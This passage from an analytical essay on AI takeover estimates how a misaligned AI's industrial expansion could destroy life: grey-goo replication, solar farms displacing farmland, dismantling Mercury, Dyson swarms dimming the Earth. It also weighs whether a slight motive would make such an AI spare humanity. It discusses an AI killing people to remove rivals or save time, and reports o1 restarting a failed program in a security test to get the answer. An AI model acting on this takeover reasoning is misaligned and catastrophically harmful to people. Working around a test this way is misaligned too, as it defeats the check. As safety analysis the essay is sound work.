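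His smallest plausible machine has about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms. It has two arms that each place about a million atoms a second, and Freitas estimates that it would need at least 100 seconds to make a copy. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. If each new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass grows as

M = M_0 e^(t/τ)

where M_0 is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. By Freitas's estimate, the carbon in all living things would make 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machines. Starting from a single machine, this takes

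t = 100 seconds × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or about two hours. Halving the biomass, as the newer census does, shortens this by little more than a minute.

The machines would also have to reach the living things they consume. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second from one starting point, they would take about a month to cover the Earth. Someone who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours, so distance wouldn't stop a deliberate attack.

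Chemistry is more of an obstacle, because the designs Freitas examined are up to 8 per cent sulphur and living matter contains only about 0.2 per cent. A machine that had to gather sulphur from its food could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or three and a half days instead of two hours. Nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine could also run short, although a better design might need less of them. Machines that consume biomass slowly face a different limit, which is regrowth. Freitas calculates that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year just to outpace it.

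He considered heat the most restrictive limit. The faster the machines work, the more they warm their surroundings, and above 100 °C they would boil the organisms they feed on. He found that, at 100 million joules per kilogram, machines that kept global warming to about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. He chose 4 °C as roughly the warming that climate monitoring would detect at once. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to find, so he concluded that vigilant defenders would have time to respond.

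The 20 months appear far too long. In Freitas's formula, that is how long the planet would take to shed 5 × 10^23 joules at that temperature, which is five times the energy he calculates for burning the whole living world and about 25 times the newer figure. Sunlight could supply the rest, but most of that sunlight would have become heat anyway. If the machines released only the 2.1 × 10^22 joules that living things contain, they could finish in about 24 days within the same 4 °C. The formula also omits the extra warming from water vapour. Including it cuts the permitted heat to roughly a quarter and lengthens the 24 days to about three months.

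In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) praised Freitas for giving concrete numbers but called the 20-month case absurd, because the machines would have to consume the biosphere without anyone noticing except by the temperature. He also pointed out that Freitas was assuming machines less efficient than plants, which need only 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon. In a faster case that lets the Earth warm further, Freitas's machines would take seven months, while machines that needed only 10 million joules per kilogram would take three weeks.

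McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, argued that the machines need not convert everything they kill. They might turn a tenth of the local biomass into copies and store the rest for later, which could spread the destruction about ten times faster without producing more heat. The relevant limit is then the minimum energy needed to kill an organism, which Freitas did not calculate. Freitas's limit applies best to an AI seeking carbon, and very little to one that is only clearing living things out of the way.

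Both critics also thought Freitas had confused detection with defence. McCluskey gave the counterexamples of AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, which people often detect early but still fail to stop. Freitas proposed a permanent guard of 10^21 microscopic robots that would inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that this system would be among the most advanced imaginable uses of the technology, and that the attackers would need much less advanced technology. Freitas, however, expected the attacking machines to require long and deliberate effort, and thought them highly unlikely to arise by accident.

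No such machine exists. The closest equivalents are bacteria and fungi, which digest only certain foods under certain conditions. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk would come from simpler machines that consumed one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Until someone builds such a machine, an AI seeking biomass would need harvesters, lorries and furnaces, and would be limited by how fast its industry could build them.

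Freitas also examined machines that don't consume living things. One kind would build itself from rock using sunlight. After about 2.6 years, its mass would equal his estimate of the mass of all living things, and it would have replaced the top centimetre of the land. Another kind would float in the air and grow using sunlight and carbon dioxide. Starting from a single machine, it could block out the Sun within two days while using only about 0.2 per cent of the air's carbon. In both cases, living things would die because the machines had taken their ground or their light.

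### Living things as occupants of land

The land that supports people is worth far more to an energy-hungry AI than their bodies. Crops and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, or roughly 6,000 square metres per person. Solar panels, with gaps between the rows, deliver about 20 watts per square metre of sunny ground, so that much ground would supply

6,000 square metres × 20 watts per square metre = 120,000 watts

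In 40 minutes, it would deliver as much energy as burning the person. The phrase "made of atoms" is therefore misleading about the danger, because an AI could have no use for anyone's body and still take the fields that feed them.

Humanity's growth is the best-documented case of one capable species displacing others. Farmland now covers more than a third of the land that is free of permanent ice, while towns, roads and other built-up areas cover about 1 per cent. Bar-On and colleagues report that the mass of plants has fallen by about half since before civilisation, which implies a loss of some 450 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with about 10 billion held in all the world's crops. People burned or built with some of the missing wood, and grazing and forestry thinned much of what still stands. But the crops that replaced the forests hold far less carbon than the trees did, so people did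 not clear the land to collect biomass.

Large animals have a different history, because people wanted their bodies. About half of the land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and human activity contributed. The mass of wild land mammals is now about a seventh of what it was before those extinctions. Whaling and the hunting of other marine mammals cut their mass to about a fifth of what it had been. Mongabay's *Biomass study finds people are wiping out wild mammals* (2018) quotes the oceanographer Paul Falkowski, who wasn't involved in the study, as saying that people have culled wild mammals "for food or pleasure in virtually all continents". Hunting can continue even when a substitute for an animal product is abundant. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but whalers took far more whales in the twentieth,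 because the oil was still useful for soap and margarine.

Across species as a whole, habitat loss has caused more decline on land than hunting has. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, ranks changes in land use as the largest cause of recent decline on land and in fresh water, followed by direct exploitation. In the sea, direct exploitation ranks first, mainly because of fishing. Exact percentages depend on how one counts the causes, because logging, for instance, both harvests trees and removes the habitat of everything that lived in them.

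Ecologists often estimate how many species a loss of habitat will eventually cost from the relation

share of species that survive ≈ (share of habitat that remains)^0.25

The exponent varies from place to place, but 0.25 is a common choice. With that value, if panels covered 40 per cent of every habitat, about 12 per cent of land species would eventually die out. The loss would rise to 44 per cent of species at 90 per cent coverage and 68 per cent at 99 per cent coverage. The losses could be smaller if the AI left the most species-rich places intact, and larger if it built on them first. These estimates leave out heat and pollution, which could kill the survivors.

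Soares uses domestic animals to explore whether usefulness would protect people. Cars replaced horses, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million by 1960. Owners stopped spending land and feed on animals that were no longer useful enough to justify it, and this didn't require anyone to want the animals' meat or carbon. Soares argues that cows survive in large numbers because people can't yet turn their parts into something more useful than a cow. Most of the remaining horses live because people like them. On this account, an AI would support people only as long as each person was worth 6,000 square metres of land to it, either for their work or because it cared about them.

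### Where the comparison with people fails

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff uses the arrival of newly intelligent species as one possible starting point for forecasts about superhuman AI. His measures include the large animals that died out after people arrived and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The share of species lost ranges from 0 to 67 per cent. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7 per cent, about thirteen times the weighted geometric mean of 0.5 per cent. He cautions that biological causes of extinction may differ from anything an AI would do, and that intelligent species may differ in kind from superhuman AI.

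The human record may understate how much life a self-sufficient machine industry could destroy. Because people need to eat, they replaced forests with crops and wild cattle with tame ones, and the total mass of mammals rose about fourfold. Machines don't need food, so their industry could replace a meadow with something that supports no life at all.

People and machines also need different places. Farmers look for rain and good soil, so they have left most deserts alone. Solar panels work best in deserts, so an AI would probably disturb desert animals and plants much earlier in its expansion than people did in theirs. Fish might even do better at first, because an AI has no use for them as food. If fishing stopped, many stocks would recover until the sea became too warm for them.

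People have also shown a good deal of restraint. They have set aside parks, banned most commercial whaling and kept animals with no economic use, because enough people cared. An AI might have similar values or lack them entirely, and we can't infer which from human history.

Finally, people could threaten an AI in a way that whales could not threaten whalers. Soares points out that a civilisation able to build one superintelligence could build a second, which might compete with the first. The first AI would therefore have a reason to remove people even if it didn't need their atoms or land. It would lose this reason if it made itself safe from rivals, but it could still want the farmland.

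## Whether space would be used instead of Earth or as well

An AI that could cover the Earth's farmland with solar panels could also build them in space, where there is far more sunlight. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Panels in a suitable orbit would get almost constant sunlight, and they wouldn't be exposed to storms or take up anyone's land. An AI that moved its industry there would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to its inhabitants, so even a slight disadvantage to working on the ground might be enough reason to move.

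Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, gives an optimistic version of this argument. He writes that people and AIs have no reason to fight, because people are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects AIs to leave the Earth "and never look back", as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. But millions of people still live in the valley, and Kenya gets close to half its electricity from geothermal wells there. Tipler also allows that AIs might take other planets apart, but he doesn't explain why they wouldn't do the same to Earth.

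The objection is still common. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "It's a big universe" among the questions that the 2025 book answers. In an online discussion, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one commenter compares the Earth to a national park. The Earth makes up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the Sun's planets, a smaller share than parks make up of the Earth's land. Another commenter replies that economic value matters more than size. By that measure the Earth would rank very high at first, since every mine and factory is here.

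### Would an indifferent AI spare a little sunlight?

By the net-gain test, an indifferent AI would take resources from both the Earth and space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count space travel among the instrumental goals that many agents would share, since reaching more places brings more resources. Going to space for more resources would not give an AI a reason to leave the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky's reply in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) uses an analogy to money. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a hole for the Earth's light would lose it 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect him to.

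Commenters on the essay object that Arnault does give money away. One puts his donations at around $100 million, over a million times the $77. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that an AI that gave something away would have no special reason to give it to people. A critic replies that people would be asking to keep what they have, so a better comparison is a company's founder asking its new owner for a small pension. Others suggest that an AI might spare its makers to show other powerful AIs that it can be trusted.

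These answers all give the AI some reason to care about the Earth, so they don't contradict Yudkowsky, who says he is refuting only the argument that AIs would leave people alone because the solar system is large. He notes that human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, far less than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a small solar system. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that caring very little might be enough to prevent many deaths from industrial expansion, but one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay warns that it may not be enough. Once an industry starts taking the Earth apart, somebody has to supply people with air and food, which takes a lot of resources.

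Trade is another possible reason to spare the Earth. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work the more productive country needs to make its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other country's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that the weaker country's work is worth more to its neighbour than its land or sunlight would be. A critic in the discussion objects that this proves only that trade might fail, and that removing people by force would have its own drawbacks. The reply is that sufficiently advanced nanotechnology would make those drawbacks negligible, which is an assumption about technology that nobody has.

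All this matters only if some AI wants nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects one to, partly because if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that an AI with a hundred desires would have a use for more energy if just one of them were open-ended. He cites o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as evidence of how hard AIs already work. In a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 started a new copy and made it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is weak evidence of a desire for anything beyond the task.

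### Data centres in orbit

Companies already plan to put data centres in space for commercial reasons. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a design for clusters of satellites that carry its AI processors and communicate by laser. It planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicting that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three".

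Forethought is more cautious in its own study. It expects orbital data centres to hold little of the world's computing before 2030, but to match the cost of those on the ground within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship rocket stays on schedule. Space could then take much, perhaps most, of the new computing built in the 2030s. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, an interview with the lead author, explains that this depends on launch costs falling to about $100 per kilogram or less. One reader of the study puts the chance of launch costs falling that far by 2032 at less than 5 per cent.

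The main attraction of space is steady sunlight. A panel in orbit that faces the Sun all the time receives 1,361 watts per square metre, about seven times the average on sunny ground. At an efficiency of 20 per cent, a 1-gigawatt site would need 3.7 square kilometres of panels in orbit, compared with 25 on the ground.

Launch is the main expense. If the whole satellite, with its panels, processors and radiators, weighs 1 kilogram for every 100 watts, the 1-gigawatt site weighs 10,000 tonnes. At $100 per kilogram, launching it would cost $1 billion, a little more than a year's electricity for a site on the ground ($880 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour). At $1,500 per kilogram, near the lowest list price for rockets flying in 2025, it would cost $15 billion, over three times the electricity bill for five years.

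An AI that controlled its own industry might care more about energy than about dollars. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift about 100 tonnes, or about 5 × 10^8 joules per kilogram of payload. A satellite that generates 100 watts per kilogram would take about two months to collect that much energy, not counting the energy used to build it. The energy needed for launches would therefore not keep an AI from using space.

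The first launches would still use the Earth's fuel, metals and factories. If satellites with a total power of 100 gigawatts burned up in the atmosphere every five years, they would leave about 200,000 tonnes of material there a year, over ten times what meteoroids bring, and the metal particles might damage the ozone layer. Crowding is a more immediate problem. SpaceX's communication satellites together already make about one course change every two minutes to avoid possible collisions, and a chain of collisions could make some orbits unusable. An AI would have its own reasons to prevent such a chain, but not to protect the ozone layer.

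Forethought's forecast also assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy. According to the study, if it did, computing might move to space sooner, but pressure to grow quickly might instead favour heavy use of non-renewable energy.

### Cooling without air or water

People make two opposite mistakes about cooling in space. Some assume it is easy because space is cold, and others that it is impossible because there is no air. A satellite can't pass its heat to air or water, but it can radiate it. A black plate at 300 kelvin that radiates from both sides sheds about 920 watts per square metre, so the 1-gigawatt site would need

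10^9 watts ÷ 920 watts per square metre ≈ 1.1 square kilometres

of radiator. This assumes that nothing warms the plate from outside. A reader's comment on *Will we really put data centers in space* treats the surroundings as equivalent to about −60 °C, since the Earth and the Sun both add heat. The plate would then take in about 117 watts on each side, and the area would rise to about 1.5 square kilometres. Warmer coolant makes up for this. With a radiator at 50 °C, the middle of the range for NVIDIA's Rubin servers, the site would need about 1 square kilometre.

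The radiators would therefore be much smaller than the panels. The Forethought interview likewise suggests that cooling may not be a major problem. Weight matters more, because every extra kilogram per square metre of radiator adds about 1,000 tonnes to the launch.

This way of cooling is better for the Earth because it evaporates no water and warms no rivers. Satellites in low orbit send some of their heat to the Earth, but those far away send almost none.

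### Taking Mercury apart

Rockets could carry the first solar collectors from Earth, but an industry that used much of the Sun's output would have to find its material in space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate how machines could get it by dismantling Mercury. In a later step of their plan, about six hours of the Sun's output would power the launch of probes to every galaxy they could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen one.

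The collectors would form a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate collectors orbiting a star. Because they are separate, the swarm doesn't need to be strong, as a solid shell would. The lightest design uses thin mirrors to focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, made into mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, could surround the Sun with 3.92 kilograms of material per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

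The process starts with 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines and electric launchers, which send material into space. Factories there turn it into collectors, and the collectors beam their power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight arrives as usable power, that a tenth of this power lifts material and that half the material is suitable for collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

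The first round shows why the loop grows so fast. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9.1 gigawatts per square kilometre, so the panels supply 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 goes to lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, which gives

3 × 10^8 watts ÷ (9 × 10^6 joules per kilogram) ≈ 34 kilograms per second

In five years the launchers would lift 5.3 million tonnes, enough for about 680 square kilometres of collectors. Those collectors could power the lifting of 680 times as much. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it would disappear in the last four years. The swarm would double about 55 times, or roughly once every seven months on average.

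Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the loop works. The Quantum Milkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calls such exploratory engineering fun but easy to criticise, and heat is a good reason to criticise it. In the model, nine-tenths of the energy, or 1.6 × 10^31 joules over the whole project, is lost or used to process material. If the machines released all of this on Mercury and kept the ground at 1,000 kelvin, already too hot for most equipment, the planet would take more than 100,000 years to radiate it. To finish in 31 years, they would have to do nearly all the processing in space and use extremely efficient launchers, or remove the heat by launching it with the rock.

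However, the swarm might not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg think the mirrors would most likely be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. If the collectors weighed 40 grams per square metre, about 1 per cent of Mercury would provide enough material for all of them. The 31-year figure is therefore more doubtful as an estimate of how long it would take to dismantle Mercury than of how long it would take to cover the Sun.

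### Which bodies would go first

The energy needed to take a body apart against its own gravity is, for a sphere of even density,

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^-11 in standard units, M is the mass and R the radius. The Earth needs slightly more than the formula gives because its core is dense. The table gives the minimum energy, before any losses.

| Body | Energy to take it apart, joules | Time in which the Sun emits as much | Joules per kilogram |
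|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10^25 | 0.2 seconds | 80,000 |
| The Moon | 1.2 × 10^29 | 5 minutes | 1.7 million |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 | 79 minutes | 5.5 million |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10^30 | 3.6 hours | 7.6 million |
| Venus | 1.6 × 10^32 | 4.8 days | 32 million |
| The Earth | 2.5 × 10^32 | 7.6 days | 42 million |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10^36 | 170 years | 1,100 million |

An AI looking for material to use in space would therefore start with small bodies. The Moon is close to Earth's factories, and Mercury gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth. Asteroids take the least energy per kilogram to remove material from, but most are far from the Sun and from one another. Earth would be the last of the rocky planets to be used, because removing a kilogram of it takes nearly eight times as much energy as removing a kilogram of Mercury.

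This order applies only to whole bodies. An AI could strip the Earth's surface for industry on the ground long before it had any use for the core. Once it had a complete swarm, it would also have enough energy to dismantle the whole planet. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, the swarm would supply that energy in about 230 days, although getting rid of the heat would take far longer. The Earth would provide as much material as 18 Mercurys. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds most of the mass within four light years. An AI that wanted that material and could extract it might end the Earth's sunlight even if it took nothing from the Earth.

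### How collectors would change the Earth's light

Collectors spread evenly around the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit, would reduce the Earth's sunlight by the same percentage as the share of the Sun's output they caught. If they caught 10 per cent, the Earth would lose 10 per cent of its sunlight. In at least one climate model, losing 6 to 9 per cent of present sunlight is enough to freeze the oceans to the equator.

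*But why would the AI kill us?* says that the biosphere would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun, but that would depend on where the AI released its waste heat. Collectors around the Sun would have to get rid of the energy they absorbed. If they radiated it from their orbits evenly in all directions, about as much power as before would reach the Earth, but as infrared. Plants can't photosynthesise with infrared, so most food chains would collapse even if the planet stayed warm. If the AI instead beamed the power to computers in the cold outer solar system, where each joule can erase more bits, the Earth would lose both its light and its heat.

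To prevent this, the AI would have to leave a gap on purpose. Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10^-10 is the least it could lose, because it counts only the light that lands on the Earth. The Sun appears as a disc from the Earth, so a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide to leave the whole disc visible. That gap would let through about 1/73,000 of the Sun's light, 30,000 times the Earth's share. The equivalent share of Arnault's fortune rises from $77 to $2.3 million. The AI could recover most of the difference by placing more collectors further out to catch the light that missed the Earth.

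The gap would also have to follow the Earth around the Sun. Collectors at Mercury's distance complete an orbit in 88 days, so any that were about to pass between the Earth and the Sun would have to steer around the gap or turn edge-on. An AI could arrange this, but a swarm built without regard for the Earth would be unlikely to leave such a gap.

### When space helps the Earth and when it becomes a threat

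Space industry probably couldn't grow soon enough to spare the Earth the first stages of industrial expansion. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, no new collectors are in place for five years, and after ten years they supply only about 2 terawatts. By then, an industry on Earth that doubled every year from 20 terawatts could have set off a runaway greenhouse effect. Sending 1,000 square kilometres of panels to Mercury at the start would raise the ten-year figure to about 2,000 terawatts, but Earth's industry would first have to build and launch them.

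Orbital data centres can help earlier, but only if they replace sites on the ground. *Will we really put data centers in space* predicts that they will cause fewer ongoing environmental harms than data centres on Earth. A company with a fixed need for computing could build its next site in orbit and save the land and water that a site on the ground would have used, but an AI with an open-ended goal could build in both places.

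Expanding into space would help Earth's environment most once heat limited how much power the AI's machines could use on Earth, perhaps at 1,200 to 12,000 terawatts. Further growth would then be easier in space. The AI might even move some of its hottest industry there, but it would have no reason to give back the farmland it had taken or repair the climate.

The threat to sunlight comes much later in the growth. A swarm would have to absorb about 2.3 × 10^25 watts to take 6 per cent of the Earth's light. Reaching that level from 1,200 terawatts would take 34 doublings, or 34 years at one doubling a year and about 20 years at the average pace of the Mercury model.

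| Power collected in space | Effect on the Earth |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 terawatts | Saves a little land and water if it replaces sites on the ground; adds launches and debris |
| 0.1 to 1,200 terawatts | Slows damage on the ground only if it replaces industry there |
| 1,200 terawatts to 10^24 watts | Gives industry room to grow without heating the Earth; takes at most 0.3 per cent of its light if the collectors surround the Sun evenly |
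| 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25 watts | Begins to change the climate, depending on where the heat goes |
| Above 2.3 × 10^25 watts | Takes more than 6 per cent of the Earth's light, and eventually nearly all of it unless the AI leaves a gap |

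## What it would cost an AI to spare the Earth

An AI able to take everything might still spare the Earth if it gave up very little by doing so. By Theorem 3, an agent takes resources from a place when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that place, so a small motive to spare the place is enough to outweigh a small gain.

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that killing people would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of this gain would come from avoiding delay, since an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a by-product. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year, or by only hours or days if AI advances as abruptly as Soares and Yudkowsky expect.

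### What a delay costs

A delay costs resources because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies recede ever faster, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even a light signal sent today could reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. That distance shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is

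3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

or about one part in 5.5 billion. In absolute terms, Ord puts the loss at about 3 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 2 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 66 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| 3 years | 1 part in 1.8 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,500 |

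Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth therefore corresponds to delays of five and a half years to two days. The proportions hold for almost any travel speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light, because slower ships could reach fewer galaxies to begin with. But they depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

An AI would lose at least 15 billion times as much from a month's delay as from leaving people the whole solar system for good. The reachable universe contains at least 10^21 stars, so giving up the Sun means giving up at most one part in 10^21 of them. Yudkowsky's $77 comparison was about an AI that had only the Sun's light to divide.

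The length of the delay depends on how much growth the AI could move into space. Suppose an AI that would otherwise expand to 1,200 terawatts on Earth stops at 120 and makes the remaining 3.3 doublings in space. Its waste heat alone would then warm the planet by about 0.2 °C instead of 2 °C. If each doubling takes 15 months in space and 12 on Earth, the delay is about 10 months, or one part in 6.6 billion. If industry grew as fast in space as on Earth, there would be no delay. At 120 terawatts, the AI would still cover an area about two-thirds the size of the Sahara if it used solar power.

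People often treat such a low price as a forecast that the AI will pay it. Whether it would depends on what it wants.

### Whether slight caring would be enough

Christiano points out that people readily spend tiny shares of their wealth on things they care little about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, help aliens or respect gods they doubt exist. He thinks training probably produces messy preferences, so we can't be confident that an AI would care nothing for the civilisation that created it.

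One critic, commenting on the notes from Redwood Research, objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. A month's delay would lose an AI only a tiny fraction of the universe, but that fraction is a quarter of a galaxy, or at least 12 billion stars. The AI would have to want humanity more than whatever it could make from those stars.

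Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, replies that people who care about something do sometimes devote a share of whatever they have to it. He says that even people who mostly want to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

The dispute is about whether Δu_i, the most an AI could lose by ruining the Earth, grows with its wealth. Suppose one AI values living people as much as a tenth of a galaxy. If each year of delay loses it three galaxies, it would accept a delay of up to 12 days to spare them. Another AI, willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had, would accept a delay of up to five and a half years. Both care slightly about people, but only the second would reliably accept the delays under discussion.

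Soares doubts that an AI would care even that much. He thinks getting a highly capable AI to care a tiny bit, after it has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as the entire problem of giving it the right goals. *But why would the AI kill us?* states this view without arguing it in depth, and refers readers to the orthogonality thesis and the "fragility of value", the idea that human values have many parts and that leaving out a few could ruin the result.

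In his reply to Christiano, Soares allows that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build whatever version it liked best, which might not be the people now alive. He compares this to humans who preserve nature but redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. The agent in the Bit Universe also changed a region it valued.

An AI's other slight preferences could also conflict with sparing the Earth. The critic who used the example of peaches suggests that an AI might want to make the planet more beautiful, grow its economy or fill it with intelligent life, and some of these projects would kill everyone. Nobody has observed which preferences a system able to take everything would keep, so both sides reason from general views about how minds form.

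### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and the probabilities in them are his rough guesses. He assumes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. He ranks three kinds of restraint by how much the AIs would have to give up. Some of the delays he gives are from the discussion below the notes.

| What the AI preserves | Guessed share of resources | Guessed delay |
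|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably under a billionth | Under 3 years, probably under 1 |
| Living people, in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth | Probably under a month, very likely under a year |
| Digital copies of people | Perhaps a trillionth | Similar to shelters |

The last row is not quite consistent, since a trillionth covers only two days. Greenblatt explains in the discussion that the AI would have to gather people to scan their brains, much as it would to put them in shelters. If both take about the same time, the AI would save little by keeping only copies.

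Redwood Research's notes put the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive fails at 20 per cent. Together these give

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, Greenblatt guesses that industrial expansion has a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. Adding deaths from the takeover itself, and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he expects about half of humanity to die and gives extinction a chance of about 25 per cent.

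In the discussion below the Redwood Research notes, he later raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 per cent. He also sees about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use more than one part in 10 billion of their resources to keep people alive, which would be enough to cover a delay of about six and a half months. One reader puts the chance that they care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The wide gap between these guesses shows that there is little evidence behind any of them.

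### Keeping people alive without keeping the Earth

An AI motivated to keep people alive won't necessarily protect anything else. Greenblatt notes that if this motive is only slight, the AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter.

Such an AI could even gain energy by moving people indoors. A resting body uses about 100 watts. If crops under lamps turn 1 per cent of the electricity into food energy, feeding one person takes

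100 watts ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 watts

The farmland and pasture that now support that person could supply 120,000 watts as a solar farm. The AI would gain 110,000 watts for each person it moved, not counting the buildings and panels. Feeding eight billion people this way would take 80 terawatts, which is four times present human energy use but under 7 per cent of what a 1,200-terawatt industry would produce.

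Ecosystems are much harder to move. One reader of Greenblatt's notes points out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would have to give up far more to carry out its plans. Greenblatt thinks an AI would more naturally care most about people. The reader replies that giving other species even some weight could greatly increase what the AI has to give up, because there are so many animals and they depend on one another in complicated ways. Broader concern would protect more of the Earth, but it would also have to be stronger to outweigh the greater sacrifice.

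People's wishes could indirectly protect some wild land. Greenblatt expects that much of an AI's effort to keep people alive would aim to satisfy their preferences, and most people would presumably rather live outdoors than in a shelter. An AI that gave weight to this preference would have a reason to preserve the climate, the farmland and whatever forests people wanted to keep, which an AI concerned only with keeping people alive would lack.

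### When a small motive fails

An AI that delays even briefly can lose much of its share of resources to competing AIs. Christiano considers this competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because going a few days faster barely changes the total that all AIs can reach but can greatly change how they divide it. Suppose two equal industries double every year and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth. It ends up 94 per cent as large as its rival, so its share of the total falls from 50 to 48.6 per cent. If they double every week instead, the same pause reduces its share to about 5 per cent.

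The rivals could avoid this by both agreeing to wait. But they could also agree to divide the Earth between them and leave people out of the deal, as one commenter on Soares's post observes. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

Impatience has a similar effect even without a rival. If an AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces that value by about one part in 1,200, some 55 million times the loss from the expanding universe. Greenblatt adds that most impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

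An AI might also fail to act on a motive it has. Companies and governments rarely do a good job of tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, because someone has to notice the task, plan it and see it through. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he doesn't rule out that it would never get round to saving anyone. The risk of error is greater for oceans and forests, since a mistake about the climate could do permanent damage before the AI corrected it.

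The threat from people is the hardest of these problems to solve with few resources while the AI is still weak. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than guarding against every new superintelligence they might build. One commenter replies that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what the person's own body uses. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might kill people to win a conflict, but expects a very powerful one to make itself safe using less than a trillionth of its resources.

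If an AI killed people, its method would affect how much other life survived. A disease that killed only people would leave forests standing, at least until industry needed the land. A nuclear war could harm both people and forests. One reader of Greenblatt's notes fears that an AI might provoke such a war, while Greenblatt guesses that the war would kill under a quarter of humanity.

### Why Levin expects few deaths or extinction

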